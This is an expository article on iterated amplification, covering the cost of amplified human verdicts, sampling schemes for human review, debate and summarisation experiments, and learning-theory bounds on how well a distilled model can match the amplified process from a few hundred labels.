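# Label budgets and query selection when amplified human judgments are expensive

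## What is a distilled model trained on, and why are its labels scarce?

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on questions that one person cannot answer well alone. The person works through each question slowly with the help of AI assistants, and a model learns to predict the resulting answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes the method and reports tests on toy problems. The trained model is quick and cheap to run, but the careful answers it learns from are slow and expensive to produce, so anyone using the method with real people has to decide how to use a small supply of them.

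A learning system needs a training signal, which is a way to tell better outputs from worse ones. The rules provide it in the game of Go, and people provide it for labelling photographs. Nobody can provide it directly for a task like securing a large computer network, because no single person can take in the whole network. Christiano and Amodei used this example to explain iterated amplification in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). A person who cannot judge the whole defence can still split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact, and can tell whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The method builds a training signal for the large task from small judgments like these.

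### Amplify, then distil

Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for a person H working with several copies of an assistant X, an AI model that takes a question and returns an answer. In this half of the loop, called amplification, H reads a question Q and asks a subquestion that would help with it. A copy of X answers, and H reads that answer before asking another subquestion. After a fixed number of steps, H writes a final answer A to Q.

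In the other half, distillation, engineers train X on the pairs (Q, A) so that it learns to produce A directly from Q, without subquestions. H can then use the retrained X as the assistant on harder questions. One pass through both halves is a *round*, although in the 2018 experiments the two halves ran in parallel.

At the start, X answers at random and is no help to H. But H can answer some easy questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers, so H then has an assistant that gets easy subquestions right. The gain per round can be small. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy alone, X can still learn from their answers.

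In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra compares the scheme with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. A slow search through possible moves improves on a neural network's first guess, and the network then learns to predict the search's result. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who wins, iterated amplification has no outside definition of a good answer, so the only standard is H's way of combining the subanswers.

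### One question from start to finish

Christiano and colleagues consider how to compare two designs for a public transit system. Engineers could train a model on ordinary human opinions, but those may be far from the best possible. They could also train it on how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. H therefore breaks the question into smaller ones: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each.

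These split again. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of riders each design serves badly, on capacity at the bottlenecks, and on how often the system will be out of service. Cost includes construction, which X might estimate from comparable projects, as well as maintenance, disruption during construction, and how to weigh spending now against spending later.

Suppose X reports that design A would carry more riders, that design B would be much cheaper, and that A needs a tunnel that might be finished late. H must then decide how much money and risk the extra riders are worth, which forecasting alone cannot settle. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such value judgments from H while it learns the facts.

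H chooses A, and that answer is the label. X trains only on the question and the answer, not on the steps between them, so it may reach A by a quite different route.

A *verdict* is an answer or rating that the amplified process produces, and the *distilled model* learns to predict verdicts without running that process. A *fast label* is a quicker, less reliable answer to the same question. It might come from a person who has looked at the two transit designs for half a minute, or from an AI model working alone. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* between fast judgments, which take roughly 30 seconds or less, and slow ones, which may involve research, experiments and discussion with other people.

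### Why not run the slow process every time?

Even if H and X together give better answers than X alone, a model that approximates them is useful because the work they require grows quickly with the depth of the decomposition. If a question splits into five subquestions, and each of those splits into five more, down four levels, the bottom level alone holds 625 questions. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, note that the number of calls to the model can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which makes running the full tree impractical for large problems.

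Distillation replaces many calls with one. Once X has learned to answer "compare the construction costs" directly, H no longer has to split that question and can build on X's answer in the next round.

Distillation usually loses some ability. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* describes amplification as adding an amount of ability a and distillation as losing an amount d, so a round is useful only if a is larger than d. Distillation also makes little sense unless the amplified system takes more resources to run than the distilled one. In the 2018 experiments, X always scored below the process it was imitating. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller think perfect distillation is unlikely in general, and suggest keeping the slow process available for questions on which the fast model needs help.

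### Where the scarcity comes from

The most obvious reason labels are scarce is the human time they take. A single slow label can take up to about five hours of deliberation and research, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation that worked on the 2018 judgment study. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check single AI-written sentences for factual accuracy without AI help, and got an average of 25.2 ratings per hour. One five-hour label therefore takes as much human time as 126 of those ratings.

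The assistants use computing time as well. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking model that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a rating. They ran it 50 times on every sentence to obtain one overall rating and a measure of confidence. That much computation may be practical for one sentence, but a transit comparison with dozens of subquestions would need many times more.

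Labels also take time to produce. When a later subquestion depends on an earlier answer, H has to wait for that answer, and extra staff cannot shorten the wait. Verdicts go out of date too, because the assistant changes after each round. Earlier verdicts came from a weaker process, which might have answered differently.

There may also be few people suited to the work. In their 2019 project proposals, Evans and colleagues doubt that people's usual ways of solving problems would give the most useful decompositions. Researchers would first have to find out which decompositions help most and then train experts to produce them.

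Christiano and colleagues partly addressed this by training a second model, H', to imitate H's individual moves (which subquestion to ask, how to combine the answers). H' and X then generated X's training data together. Learning to split a question should take fewer examples than learning to answer it, though the experiments still needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H per task. A hand-coded algorithm stood in for H throughout, so the experiments did not test whether people can usefully split up messy real questions.

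If H is a real person, the remedy would ease the shortage but not end it. H' has to learn from human work and needs new examples as X changes, and its errors pass into X's training data. Checking the distilled model against the real process still requires judgments from the real H.

### A faithful model copies the mistakes

*Fidelity* is how often the distilled model agrees with a fresh verdict on the questions it will face. One can estimate it by collecting new verdicts on a sample of those questions and calculating the fraction the model matches. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of measure in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* for "student" networks trained to imitate "teacher" networks. They distinguished it from generalization, which is how well the student predicts unseen data, and pointed out that a student that matched its teacher perfectly could not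 outperform it.

Fidelity measures how often a model agrees with the amplified process, not how often it is correct. Suppose the process answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. A model with 100% fidelity also gets 80% right and makes the same mistakes. A model with 90% fidelity could get anywhere from 70% to 90% right, depending on whether it disagrees with the process on questions the process got right or on ones it got wrong.

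*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that agreement between student and teacher language models was only weakly related to student performance, and that the relation was negative on two sets of arithmetic problems. Students also rarely match their teachers perfectly. In the small-dataset experiments of *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement was always below 100%. When the teacher is a human process, agreement is further limited because H may not give the same verdict twice.

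Fidelity is still the natural target, because the transit question has no answer key to check against. But a faithful model is only as good as the process it imitates, and the evidence on people working with AI assistants is mixed. Jain and colleagues sent people only the sentences on which their fact-checking model had low confidence, along with the evidence it had found. The combined system was right 91.3% of the time, against 87.7% for the model alone. But when the display also included the model's own explanations, ratings and confidence, people relied too much on the model.

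Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on safety-related tasks. One form of help they tried resembles amplification with some roles swapped. An AI model split the task into subtasks and pre-filled the answers it was confident about, and the person edited those and answered the rest.

Panels of three people answered 62.5% of questions correctly without help and 64.5% with it. But on the questions that the model got wrong when working alone, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with help. On one dataset the assistant had pre-filled 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its work. The comparison is observational, so some of the drop may have other causes.

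If the same thing happened in iterated amplification, the assistant's errors would pass into the verdicts, and the distilled model would learn them before becoming the next assistant. The model's fidelity to those verdicts could still look excellent throughout.

### What $200,000 buys

Suppose an organisation wants a distilled model to answer 100,000 questions. The figures in this example are fictitious. The organisation's *label budget*, which covers labels of every kind, is $200,000. A verdict costs $400, covering H's time and the assistants' computation, and a fast label costs $1. The unlabelled questions form the *pool*, and sending one of them to be judged is a *query*.

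The whole budget buys 500 verdicts, one for every 200 questions in the pool. Verdicts on every question would cost $40 million. Fast labels on every question would cost $100,000, leaving enough for 250 verdicts. Time may be a tighter limit than money, because 500 verdicts at five hours each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

So the organisation has to choose which questions to ask. A random 500 would give a fair picture of the pool, but many might be easy questions the model would have got right anyway. Picking the hard ones might teach the model more, but the training set would no longer look like the pool.

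It also has to choose how careful each verdict should be. If having a second person check every verdict doubled the price, the budget would cover 250 verdicts. A hastier process at $200 per verdict would give 1,000, but each would be less reliable.

The organisation also has to decide how many of its 500 verdicts to keep for testing. The model cannot train on those, or the test would overstate its fidelity. Holding back 100 leaves 400 for training. If the organisation kept none for testing, the model would have a little more to learn from, but there would be no reliable estimate of its fidelity.

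## How many human judgments does iterated amplification need?

Suppose people answered a question by splitting it up, with no trained model to help. One person splits it into four subquestions, others split each of those into four more, and so on for five levels below the original question. Those levels contain 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 questions, so a single answer would take 1,365 human steps, counting the original. At five minutes a step, that would be almost 114 hours of work. At $10 a step, it would cost $13,650, so a budget of $200,000 would pay for 14 answers.

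Once X has learned to answer the subquestions, each verdict takes only one human step, at the top of the tree. If X learns one level per round, starting from the bottom, H can give verdicts on the original questions in the sixth round. Six rounds of 500 verdicts take 3,000 human steps, whereas 500 complete trees would take 682,500. Going one level deeper would add 500 steps with distillation and roughly quadruple the total without it.

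This assumes that X answers about as well as the people it replaces, although errors can build up over the rounds. It also leaves only about 83 verdicts per round, because the organisation can afford 500 in total.

Some of those judgments may have to go to questions from outside the pool. Christiano and colleagues point out that X's training questions must cover the subquestions H will ask, as well as the questions people want answered for their own sake. Their toy tasks came with a suitable mix. A pool of comparisons between transit designs might contain no question as narrow as how often one line will be out of service, so the system's designers would have to add such questions.

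### A model that imitates the person

Christiano and colleagues reduced the human work further with H', the model that imitates H's moves. Their system runs four processes at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every move. Each record contains the question, the subquestions H asked, X's answers to them, and H's final answer.
2. H' trains on the records. From the exchange so far, it learns to predict H's next subquestion or, at the end, H's final answer.
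3. H' takes H's place and works through many new questions with X, which produces pairs of questions and answers.
4. X trains on those pairs, and the improved X goes back to helping both H and H'.

People work only on the sample that the system records. In the transit example, H might ask three questions, about ridership, cost and the tunnel that could finish late, and then choose design A, which gives H' four examples to learn from. In the 2018 experiments, H' and X needed between 3 and 10 calls each to produce an answer. At that rate, 500 verdicts would yield between 1,500 and 5,000 examples. H' and X can then produce as many training answers as the computing budget allows. In those experiments, generating these answers roughly doubled the computation per question compared with training X on known correct answers.

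H' needs new examples throughout training because it must predict how H will react to X's answers, which are mostly useless early on. In the toy tasks, H returned a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. An H' trained only on examples from this early period would learn to return a question mark even for questions that a better X could help answer.

### Thousands of calls instead of millions of examples

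Christiano and colleagues counted the calls to H on each of their five tasks:

| Task | What X had to work out | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a connected group of points | 20,000 |
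| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning, in which X trained directly on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. The difference is roughly a thousandfold.

The shuffling task shows how iterated amplification reduces the number of human judgments needed. To find where an item lands after ten shuffles, H asks where it lands after five, and then where an item in that position lands after five more. For eleven shuffles, H looks up one extra step. The same rule works for every shuffle, so H' has little to learn, whereas X has to give the final position directly for shuffles it has never seen. The two tasks with the most complicated decompositions, union find and shortest path, also needed the most calls.

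But the hand-written algorithm that stood in for H followed its rule perfectly and required almost no resources to call. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more calls, because imitating a person might take a high-quality language model. They still expected a saving, since splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering it alone.

That seems plausible for a subquestion about tunnel costs. It is less clear for H's final step, deciding how much money the extra riders are worth, because there may be no short rule that captures that judgment. On the other hand, the 2018 models started with no knowledge of the world. A current language model has already learned a lot about how people break problems down, so it might need fewer examples. The toy experiments cannot show which of these effects is larger.

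The running budget of $200,000 covers 6,000 calls at about $33 each, or 24,000 calls at about $8. If a $400 verdict contains between 3 and 10 moves, each move costs between $40 and $133, so the organisation could not afford even the easiest of the five toy tasks.

### Asking about a random fraction of cases

In essays on the website Arbital around 2016, Christiano had described another way to save human time. *Human in counterfactual loop* concerns machines that trade assets or operate heavy equipment and need human judgment about each action. Whenever such a machine needs feedback, it predicts what a person would say and acts on the prediction. With a small probability ε (0.001% in Christiano's example), it also consults the person. The real answer can arrive long after the machine has acted, and the predictor learns from it.

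If a verdict costs c and a prediction costs m, the average cost per decision is εc + m. For the organisation, c is $400, and m is small enough to ignore:

| Fraction ε | Verdicts from 100,000 questions | Human cost per question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | $400 | $40 million |
| 1% | 1,000 | $4 | $400,000 |
| 0.5% | 500 | $2 | $200,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | $0.40 | $40,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 | $0.004 | $400 |

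The organisation's budget corresponds to a fraction ε of 0.5%. At 0.001%, it would get one verdict from its whole pool and would need 50 million questions to collect 500. Lowering ε reduces the human judgment used per decision, but not the number of verdicts the predictor needs to learn from. Very small fractions therefore suit systems that make very many similar decisions, or many similar systems that share their data.

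Asking about fewer cases also gives people more time for each one. If the organisation could pay for one minute of checking per question, the same budget would let its staff spend 200 minutes on each of 0.5% of the questions. Christiano argues that a predictor trained on unhurried judgments could do better than a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure.

He gives two reasons for not reducing ε to zero. People who are almost never consulted forget how to do the job, although one person could oversee thousands of machines and review only a few decisions a day. The predictor also needs some direct evidence of what people would say, and how much depends on what other information it has. For example, someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that dropping them would be unwelcome without having seen many examples.

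Choosing the cases at random also helps guard against differences between training and deployment. Developers usually collect a training set, train a model and then deploy it. The questions may then change, or the model may have learned a pattern that held only in the training set. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes drawing the cases for human review after the model has already acted on them. If the model cannot predict which cases will be drawn, the checked cases cannot differ systematically from the unchecked ones. A model that behaves well on the checked cases should then behave well on the rest, though a small sample can still be unrepresentative by chance.

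H can also rate X's answers instead of writing answers for X to copy. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* explains why this can take more human time. Developers can reuse a database of human answers to train many models, but a rating applies to one model's answer. As the model improves, it gives different answers, and people have to rate those too.

Christiano's remedy is an evaluator, a second model that learns to predict people's ratings. The evaluator trains the question-answering model, while people rate enough answers to keep the evaluator accurate. He leaves open whether people should give scores or choose the better of two answers. Choosing still works as the answers improve, whereas a scoring scale needs regular adjustment.

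Christiano also recommends semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. In the reinforcement learning version, the model would act in every case but receive a human rating in only a few. In 2017 preference-learning experiments, Christiano and other researchers trained a model on people's comparisons. A year later, he and colleagues suspected that many important uses of iterated amplification would work this way, with a reward model learning from the amplified process and X training to maximise the reward.

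### 100,000 labels for summarising books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) gave real people part of H's role. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

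People labelled single nodes of this tree, either by writing a summary or by comparing summaries the model had written. A person working on an upper node saw the model's summaries of the parts below, so they did not have to read the book. The project used about 100,000 labels, and the organisation could buy that many only at $2 each.

Wu and colleagues estimated that people took 2.5 minutes to read a passage at the bottom of the tree and 4 minutes to write a summary of it. Comparing two summaries took 1.5 minutes on top of the reading. People usually made three comparisons per passage, so they shared the reading time across them, and in practice each comparison took about 1.8 minutes.

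Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average, and summarising it took over an hour more. Wu and colleagues calculated that the time people spent on their 100,000 labels would have been enough to summarise at most 2,000 books.

Splitting the book into passages saved time only because a model filled in the rest of the tree, so a person could work on one node. If people had summarised all 200 passages at 6.5 minutes each, the bottom level alone would have taken them nearly 22 hours, far longer than reading the book.

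More labels did not always help. Early in the project, people labelled only the opening passages of each book and the first summary that combined them. A model trained on this small part of the tree did about as well on whole books as models trained on all of it. The last large model that Wu and colleagues trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before, and they could not explain why. The possible causes they suggested included poor input summaries at the upper levels, too little tuning and a bug.

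The kind of label also mattered. In tests on the opening passages, a model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. Comparisons also took about a third as long to collect as written summaries, so they were a better use of labeling time once the model could already write a reasonable summary.

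Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as human-written summaries sometimes did, but on average the model's summaries were still much worse. Labelling single nodes can also miss mistakes. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's "hand". The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model, working from the passage alone, reported a proposal of marriage. People labelling an upper node judged the summary against the text the model had received, so they would not have checked such an error against the book. Labelling took less work partly because nobody had to trace mistakes back to their source.

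The project also left out two parts of iterated amplification. A fixed program split up the books, so people never had to choose useful subquestions. Wu and colleagues also did not distil the tree into a single model that summarizes a book directly. Such a model would have had to process an entire book at once, and it would have saved little computation because most of the computation was at the bottom of the tree. The 100,000 labels therefore cover only learning to answer subquestions and combine the answers, on one kind of task, without the final distillation.

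### Minutes and dollars per verdict

Debate experiments give a closer estimate of what a verdict on a whole question costs. In these, two experts argue for opposing answers, and a judge who lacks their knowledge decides between them. If the experts are AI models, the judge's decision resembles an amplified verdict, since a person reaches it with AI help.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, collected 413 verdicts from 19 people between February and August 2023. The judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read. They either heard two debaters or questioned a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultation. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultations.

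A human debate needs two debaters and a judge to produce one verdict. If the language model GPT-4 replaces the debaters, only the judge has to be paid. However, accuracy was 78% after GPT-4 debates, compared with 84% after human debates, and debate no longer had an advantage over consultation. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant with so few sessions.

Michael and colleagues also penalized judges for each extra round they requested. A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds requested. Raising p from 80% to about 83% offsets the penalty for one more round. Judges still often stopped too soon. In a third of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing sides.

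They suggest training an AI judge on human verdicts and using it to train AI debaters, much as Christiano's evaluator would train a question-answering model. People would keep judging new topics and newer debaters to keep the AI judge accurate. Those verdicts could be hard to collect, because a human judge must not already know the answer, and people learn about a subject as they judge more questions on it. In the experiment, each person could judge only one question per story. Setting up the work is also slow. Nearly a year passed between the pilots and the final results.

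*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the time per verdict. People with strong views about COVID-19 judged whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o debated the claim for three rounds, and in another 448, a single copy argued for one side. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing one side.

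To find suitable judges, Rahman and colleagues paid 650 people about $16 an hour to fill in a survey, plus a one-third fee to the recruitment platform, which brought the rate to about $21.33 an hour. If the debate sessions had cost the same, each verdict would have come to about $3.90. The survey cost $1,973, which adds $2.20 for each of the 896 sessions. An organisation that kept the same judges for longer could spread the survey's cost over more sessions.

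*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gives a similar time for legal work. In a simulation, people checked whether court cases met a list of requirements, with or without an AI assistant. Each group produced 204 evaluations. Participants had at most 10 minutes per case, while court staff usually take about four. If time ran out, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied. The limit kept the cost down, but it could also turn an unfinished check into an approval, and a model trained on such verdicts could not distinguish that approval from a real one.

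At $21.33 an hour, the organisation's $200,000 buys 9,375 hours of work. Its own $400 verdicts take five hours each, which works out at $80 an hour for a more expert person and the computation. The measured times would give these numbers of labels:

| Source of the time | Work for one label | Time | Labels at $21.33 an hour | Labels at $80 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Choose the better of two passage summaries | 1.8 minutes | 312,500 | 83,300 |
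| Wu and colleagues | Read a passage and summarise it | 6.5 minutes | 86,500 | 23,100 |
| *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* | Review a court case | 10 minutes at most | 56,250 or more | 15,000 or more |
| Rahman and colleagues | Judge a claim after an AI debate | 11 minutes | 51,100 | 13,600 |
| Wu and colleagues | Read a book and summarise it | 13 hours | 721 | 192 |
| Running example | Give a careful verdict | 5 hours | 1,875 | 500 |

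The figures leave out recruitment and rejected work, and the lower hourly rate leaves out the assistants' computation.

A cheap assisted verdict is worth buying only if the assistance improves it. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges, which were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost the same as people. When they gave the AI judges personal backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs taken from real survey respondents, accuracy rose to 78.5%. On those claims, the organisation could have bought labels of similar or better accuracy without paying human judges.

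*Confirmation bias* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It tested several ways of helping human judges and found no overall advantage. The researchers knew of no published test in which a structured method had beaten letting people consult a modern frontier model that was free to give its own view.

The ten-minute verdicts also came from questions that people could answer in ten minutes. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters sources in advance, and the legal study gave people the case files and a list of requirements to check. A person comparing two transit systems would first have to decide what to ask. If the organisation paid for only 11 minutes per verdict at its usual hourly rate, it could collect 13,600 verdicts, but few would involve the kind of deliberation that made the $400 verdict worth imitating.

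## How closely can a model match the process after a few hundred random verdicts?

The simplest way to use the budget is to draw 500 questions from the pool at random, get a verdict on each, and train a model on the results. Any cleverer way of choosing questions has to beat this. Learning theory provides guarantees for random sampling that hold whatever the questions are like, as long as the model is later used on questions from the same pool.

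The guarantees are easiest to prove when the learner picks from a fixed, finite list of candidate models. Textbooks write the number of candidates as |H|, where H is the list and not the person H. For example, if each candidate is a rule that either uses or ignores each of 20 considerations about transit designs, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, candidates.

### If one candidate always matches

Suppose one of the candidates gives the same answer as the amplified process on every question. The learner does not know which one, so it discards every candidate that disagrees with any of the n verdicts and picks a survivor. The danger is that a poor candidate survives by luck. Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, a set of lecture slides, calculates how likely this is:

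1. A candidate that disagrees with the process on more than a fraction ε of the pool matches one random verdict with probability below 1 − ε. It matches all n with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. Even if every candidate were this poor, the chance that at least one survived would be at most |H| × e^(−εn).
3. Let δ be the acceptable risk that the guarantee fails. Setting the chance in step 2 equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound:

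error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

With 500 verdicts, 2²⁰ candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound is (13.86 + 3.00)/500, or about 3.4%. The organisation could be 95% confident that the surviving model disagreed with the process on no more than about 3,400 of its 100,000 questions. The length of the list has little effect on the bound. A 21st consideration would double the number of candidates but add only 0.14 percentage points.

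Mohri gives an example with a shorter list of rules. A rule about ten yes-or-no features can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 59,049 possible rules. If one of them is exactly right, 149 labelled examples are enough for an error of at most 10% with 98% confidence. At $400 each, the labels would cost $59,600.

### If no candidate does

Usually no candidate matches the process on every question, so a learner that discards candidates after a single disagreement might discard them all. It has to count disagreements and choose the candidate with the fewest, and a count from 500 questions is only an estimate.

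A result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate can be. For one candidate, the error rate on n random verdicts differs from the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Multiplying by |H| and solving as before gives:

gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

With the same numbers, the gap is √((13.86 + 3.69)/1000), or about 13 percentage points. A model that disagreed with 15% of the 500 verdicts might therefore disagree with as many as 28% of verdicts across the pool. For a single model fixed before anyone saw the verdicts, the gap would be about 6 points. It is larger here because the model was chosen from a million candidates for how well it matched the verdicts.

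The chosen candidate can also fall short of the best one by twice the gap, as Bloch shows in his lecture notes. It may have looked 13 points better than it is, while the best candidate looked 13 points worse. The organisation could then be sure only that its choice is within about 26 points of the best candidate.

| Verdicts | Cost | Error if one candidate always matches | Gap if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
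| 100 | $40,000 | 16.9% | 29.6 points |
| 250 | $100,000 | 6.7% | 18.7 points |
| 500 | $200,000 | 3.4% | 13.2 points |
| 1,000 | $400,000 | 1.7% | 9.4 points |
| 8,000 | $3.2 million | 0.2% | 3.3 points |

When one candidate always matches, the bound shrinks with 1/n, so doubling the number of verdicts halves it. When none does, the gap shrinks with 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many verdicts. *Lecture-06*, from a course at the Indian Institute of Science, describes the sample needed for the same guarantee as quadratically larger. With a million cheap labels, the gap would be only 0.3 points, so the slower rate would hardly matter. But at $400 a verdict, reducing the gap from 13 points to 3.4 would take about 7,700 verdicts and cost $3.1 million.

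The slower rate comes from chance variation in the counts. If one candidate disagrees with the process on 17% of the pool and another on 20%, the learner should expect 85 and 100 disagreements among 500 verdicts. Either count could easily be off by nine, so the worse candidate will sometimes look better.

### The noise ceiling

Because H may not give the same verdict twice, no candidate is guaranteed to match every verdict. The *noise ceiling* is the highest fidelity any model can reach given this inconsistency.

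Imagine that the organisation runs the process twice, independently, on a sample of yes-or-no questions, and the two runs agree 82% of the time. The majority verdict on a question is the one the process gives more often. If each run gives the majority verdict with the same probability p on every question, two runs agree when both give it or neither does:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.82

This simplifies to p(1 − p) = 0.09, so p is 0.9. A model cannot predict which runs will depart from the majority verdict, so always predicting the majority verdict gives the highest possible agreement with fresh verdicts, which is 90%.

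The ceiling is higher than 82% because only H's verdicts are noisy when a model is compared with H. A model with 88% fidelity would agree with H more often than H agrees with itself.

If p varies between questions, the ceiling is lower. Two runs would also agree 82% of the time if the process always gave the same verdict on 64% of questions and was equally likely to give either verdict on the other 36%. A model could then reach only 82%. So an agreement rate of 82% means the ceiling is between 82% and 90%. Estimating the agreement rate from second verdicts on 50 questions would cost $20,000 and leave a standard error of about 5 points.

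The rate can still be faster than 1/√n when verdicts are noisy. Suppose one candidate always gives the majority verdict, and each verdict has a 10% chance of differing from it. A rival that differs from this candidate on a fraction d of the pool can look as good only if the verdicts agree with the rival on at least half of the sampled questions where the two differ. This happens with probability at most (1 − 0.4d)ⁿ.

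Solving as before gives a d of at most 16.86/(0.4 × 500), or 8.4%. The chosen model's fidelity would be at least 83%, compared with a maximum of 90%, and the gap would shrink in proportion to 1/n. Noise makes each verdict less informative, which also limits how many verdicts an active learner can save by choosing its questions. The slow rate becomes a problem when no candidate captures the majority verdict, which is likely if the list contains only simple rules.

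### Why the bounds say little about large networks

A large network can represent far more than a checklist can, but that makes the list of candidates enormous. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings. With 500 verdicts, the formula for an imperfect match gives a gap of about 9,400. Two error rates can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is true but useless, which theorists call vacuous.

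Training only a small part of the network does not solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a reward model that learns one weight for each feature a pretrained network computes. LLaMA 7B provides 4,096 features. Even if each weight could take only two values, the bound on the gap for 500 verdicts would be 1.7, which is still vacuous.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained better bounds by counting the bits needed to describe the trained model, so that models with shorter descriptions get stronger guarantees. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those bounds held only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. The 2024 paper obtained informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters, but these bounds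 concern predicting the next piece of text, which needs no human labels.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied a problem closer to the organisation's in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions and heavily compressed the changes from training. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the model's guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 points of its measured accuracy.

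Their datasets contained between 439,000 and 2.5 million questions, all with answers a computer could check. In the three smaller datasets, the limited number of questions accounted for 7 or 8 points of the gap between guaranteed and measured accuracy. That part of the gap is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions, so with 500 questions it would be about 30 times larger and the method could not guarantee any accuracy.

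A model may still do well when the bound is vacuous. The bounds don't account for which settings training is likely to reach, and a pretrained network starts from settings that already encode a lot.

### Choosing among abilities the model already has

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between eliciting an ability and teaching one. A model might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example can show it which kind of answer to give without teaching it any arithmetic. Similarly, a model might already be able to compare transit designs as an engineer, an accountant or an angry commuter would. The verdicts would then help select the approach closest to H's.

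A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so 500 verdicts carry at most 500 bits, or about 266 if each has a 10% chance of differing from the majority verdict. Picking one of a million abilities a model already has takes only 20 bits, but a few hundred bits would teach it little about transport economics. The model can also learn something from the wording of the questions, and it would learn much more from H's written reasons.

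In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) put an upper limit on how much information a model needs to reach a given score on a task. They searched for short programs that adapted the model to the task using a prompt, training examples or new weights stored in the program. The limit was the program's length in bits, including the stored data.

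A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the pretrained model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Without adaptation, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Most of the ability came from pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached 67.6% with the smaller pretrained Olmo3-7B, but never more than 1.1% when they started the same model from random weights.

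Getting the best possible score took far more information. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its maximum on GSM8K, and SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training (further training on instructions and tasks), programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had included the training data for these tasks, which may partly explain this. The organisation could save verdicts by starting from a post-trained model, but probably fewer if its questions were unlike the post-training data.

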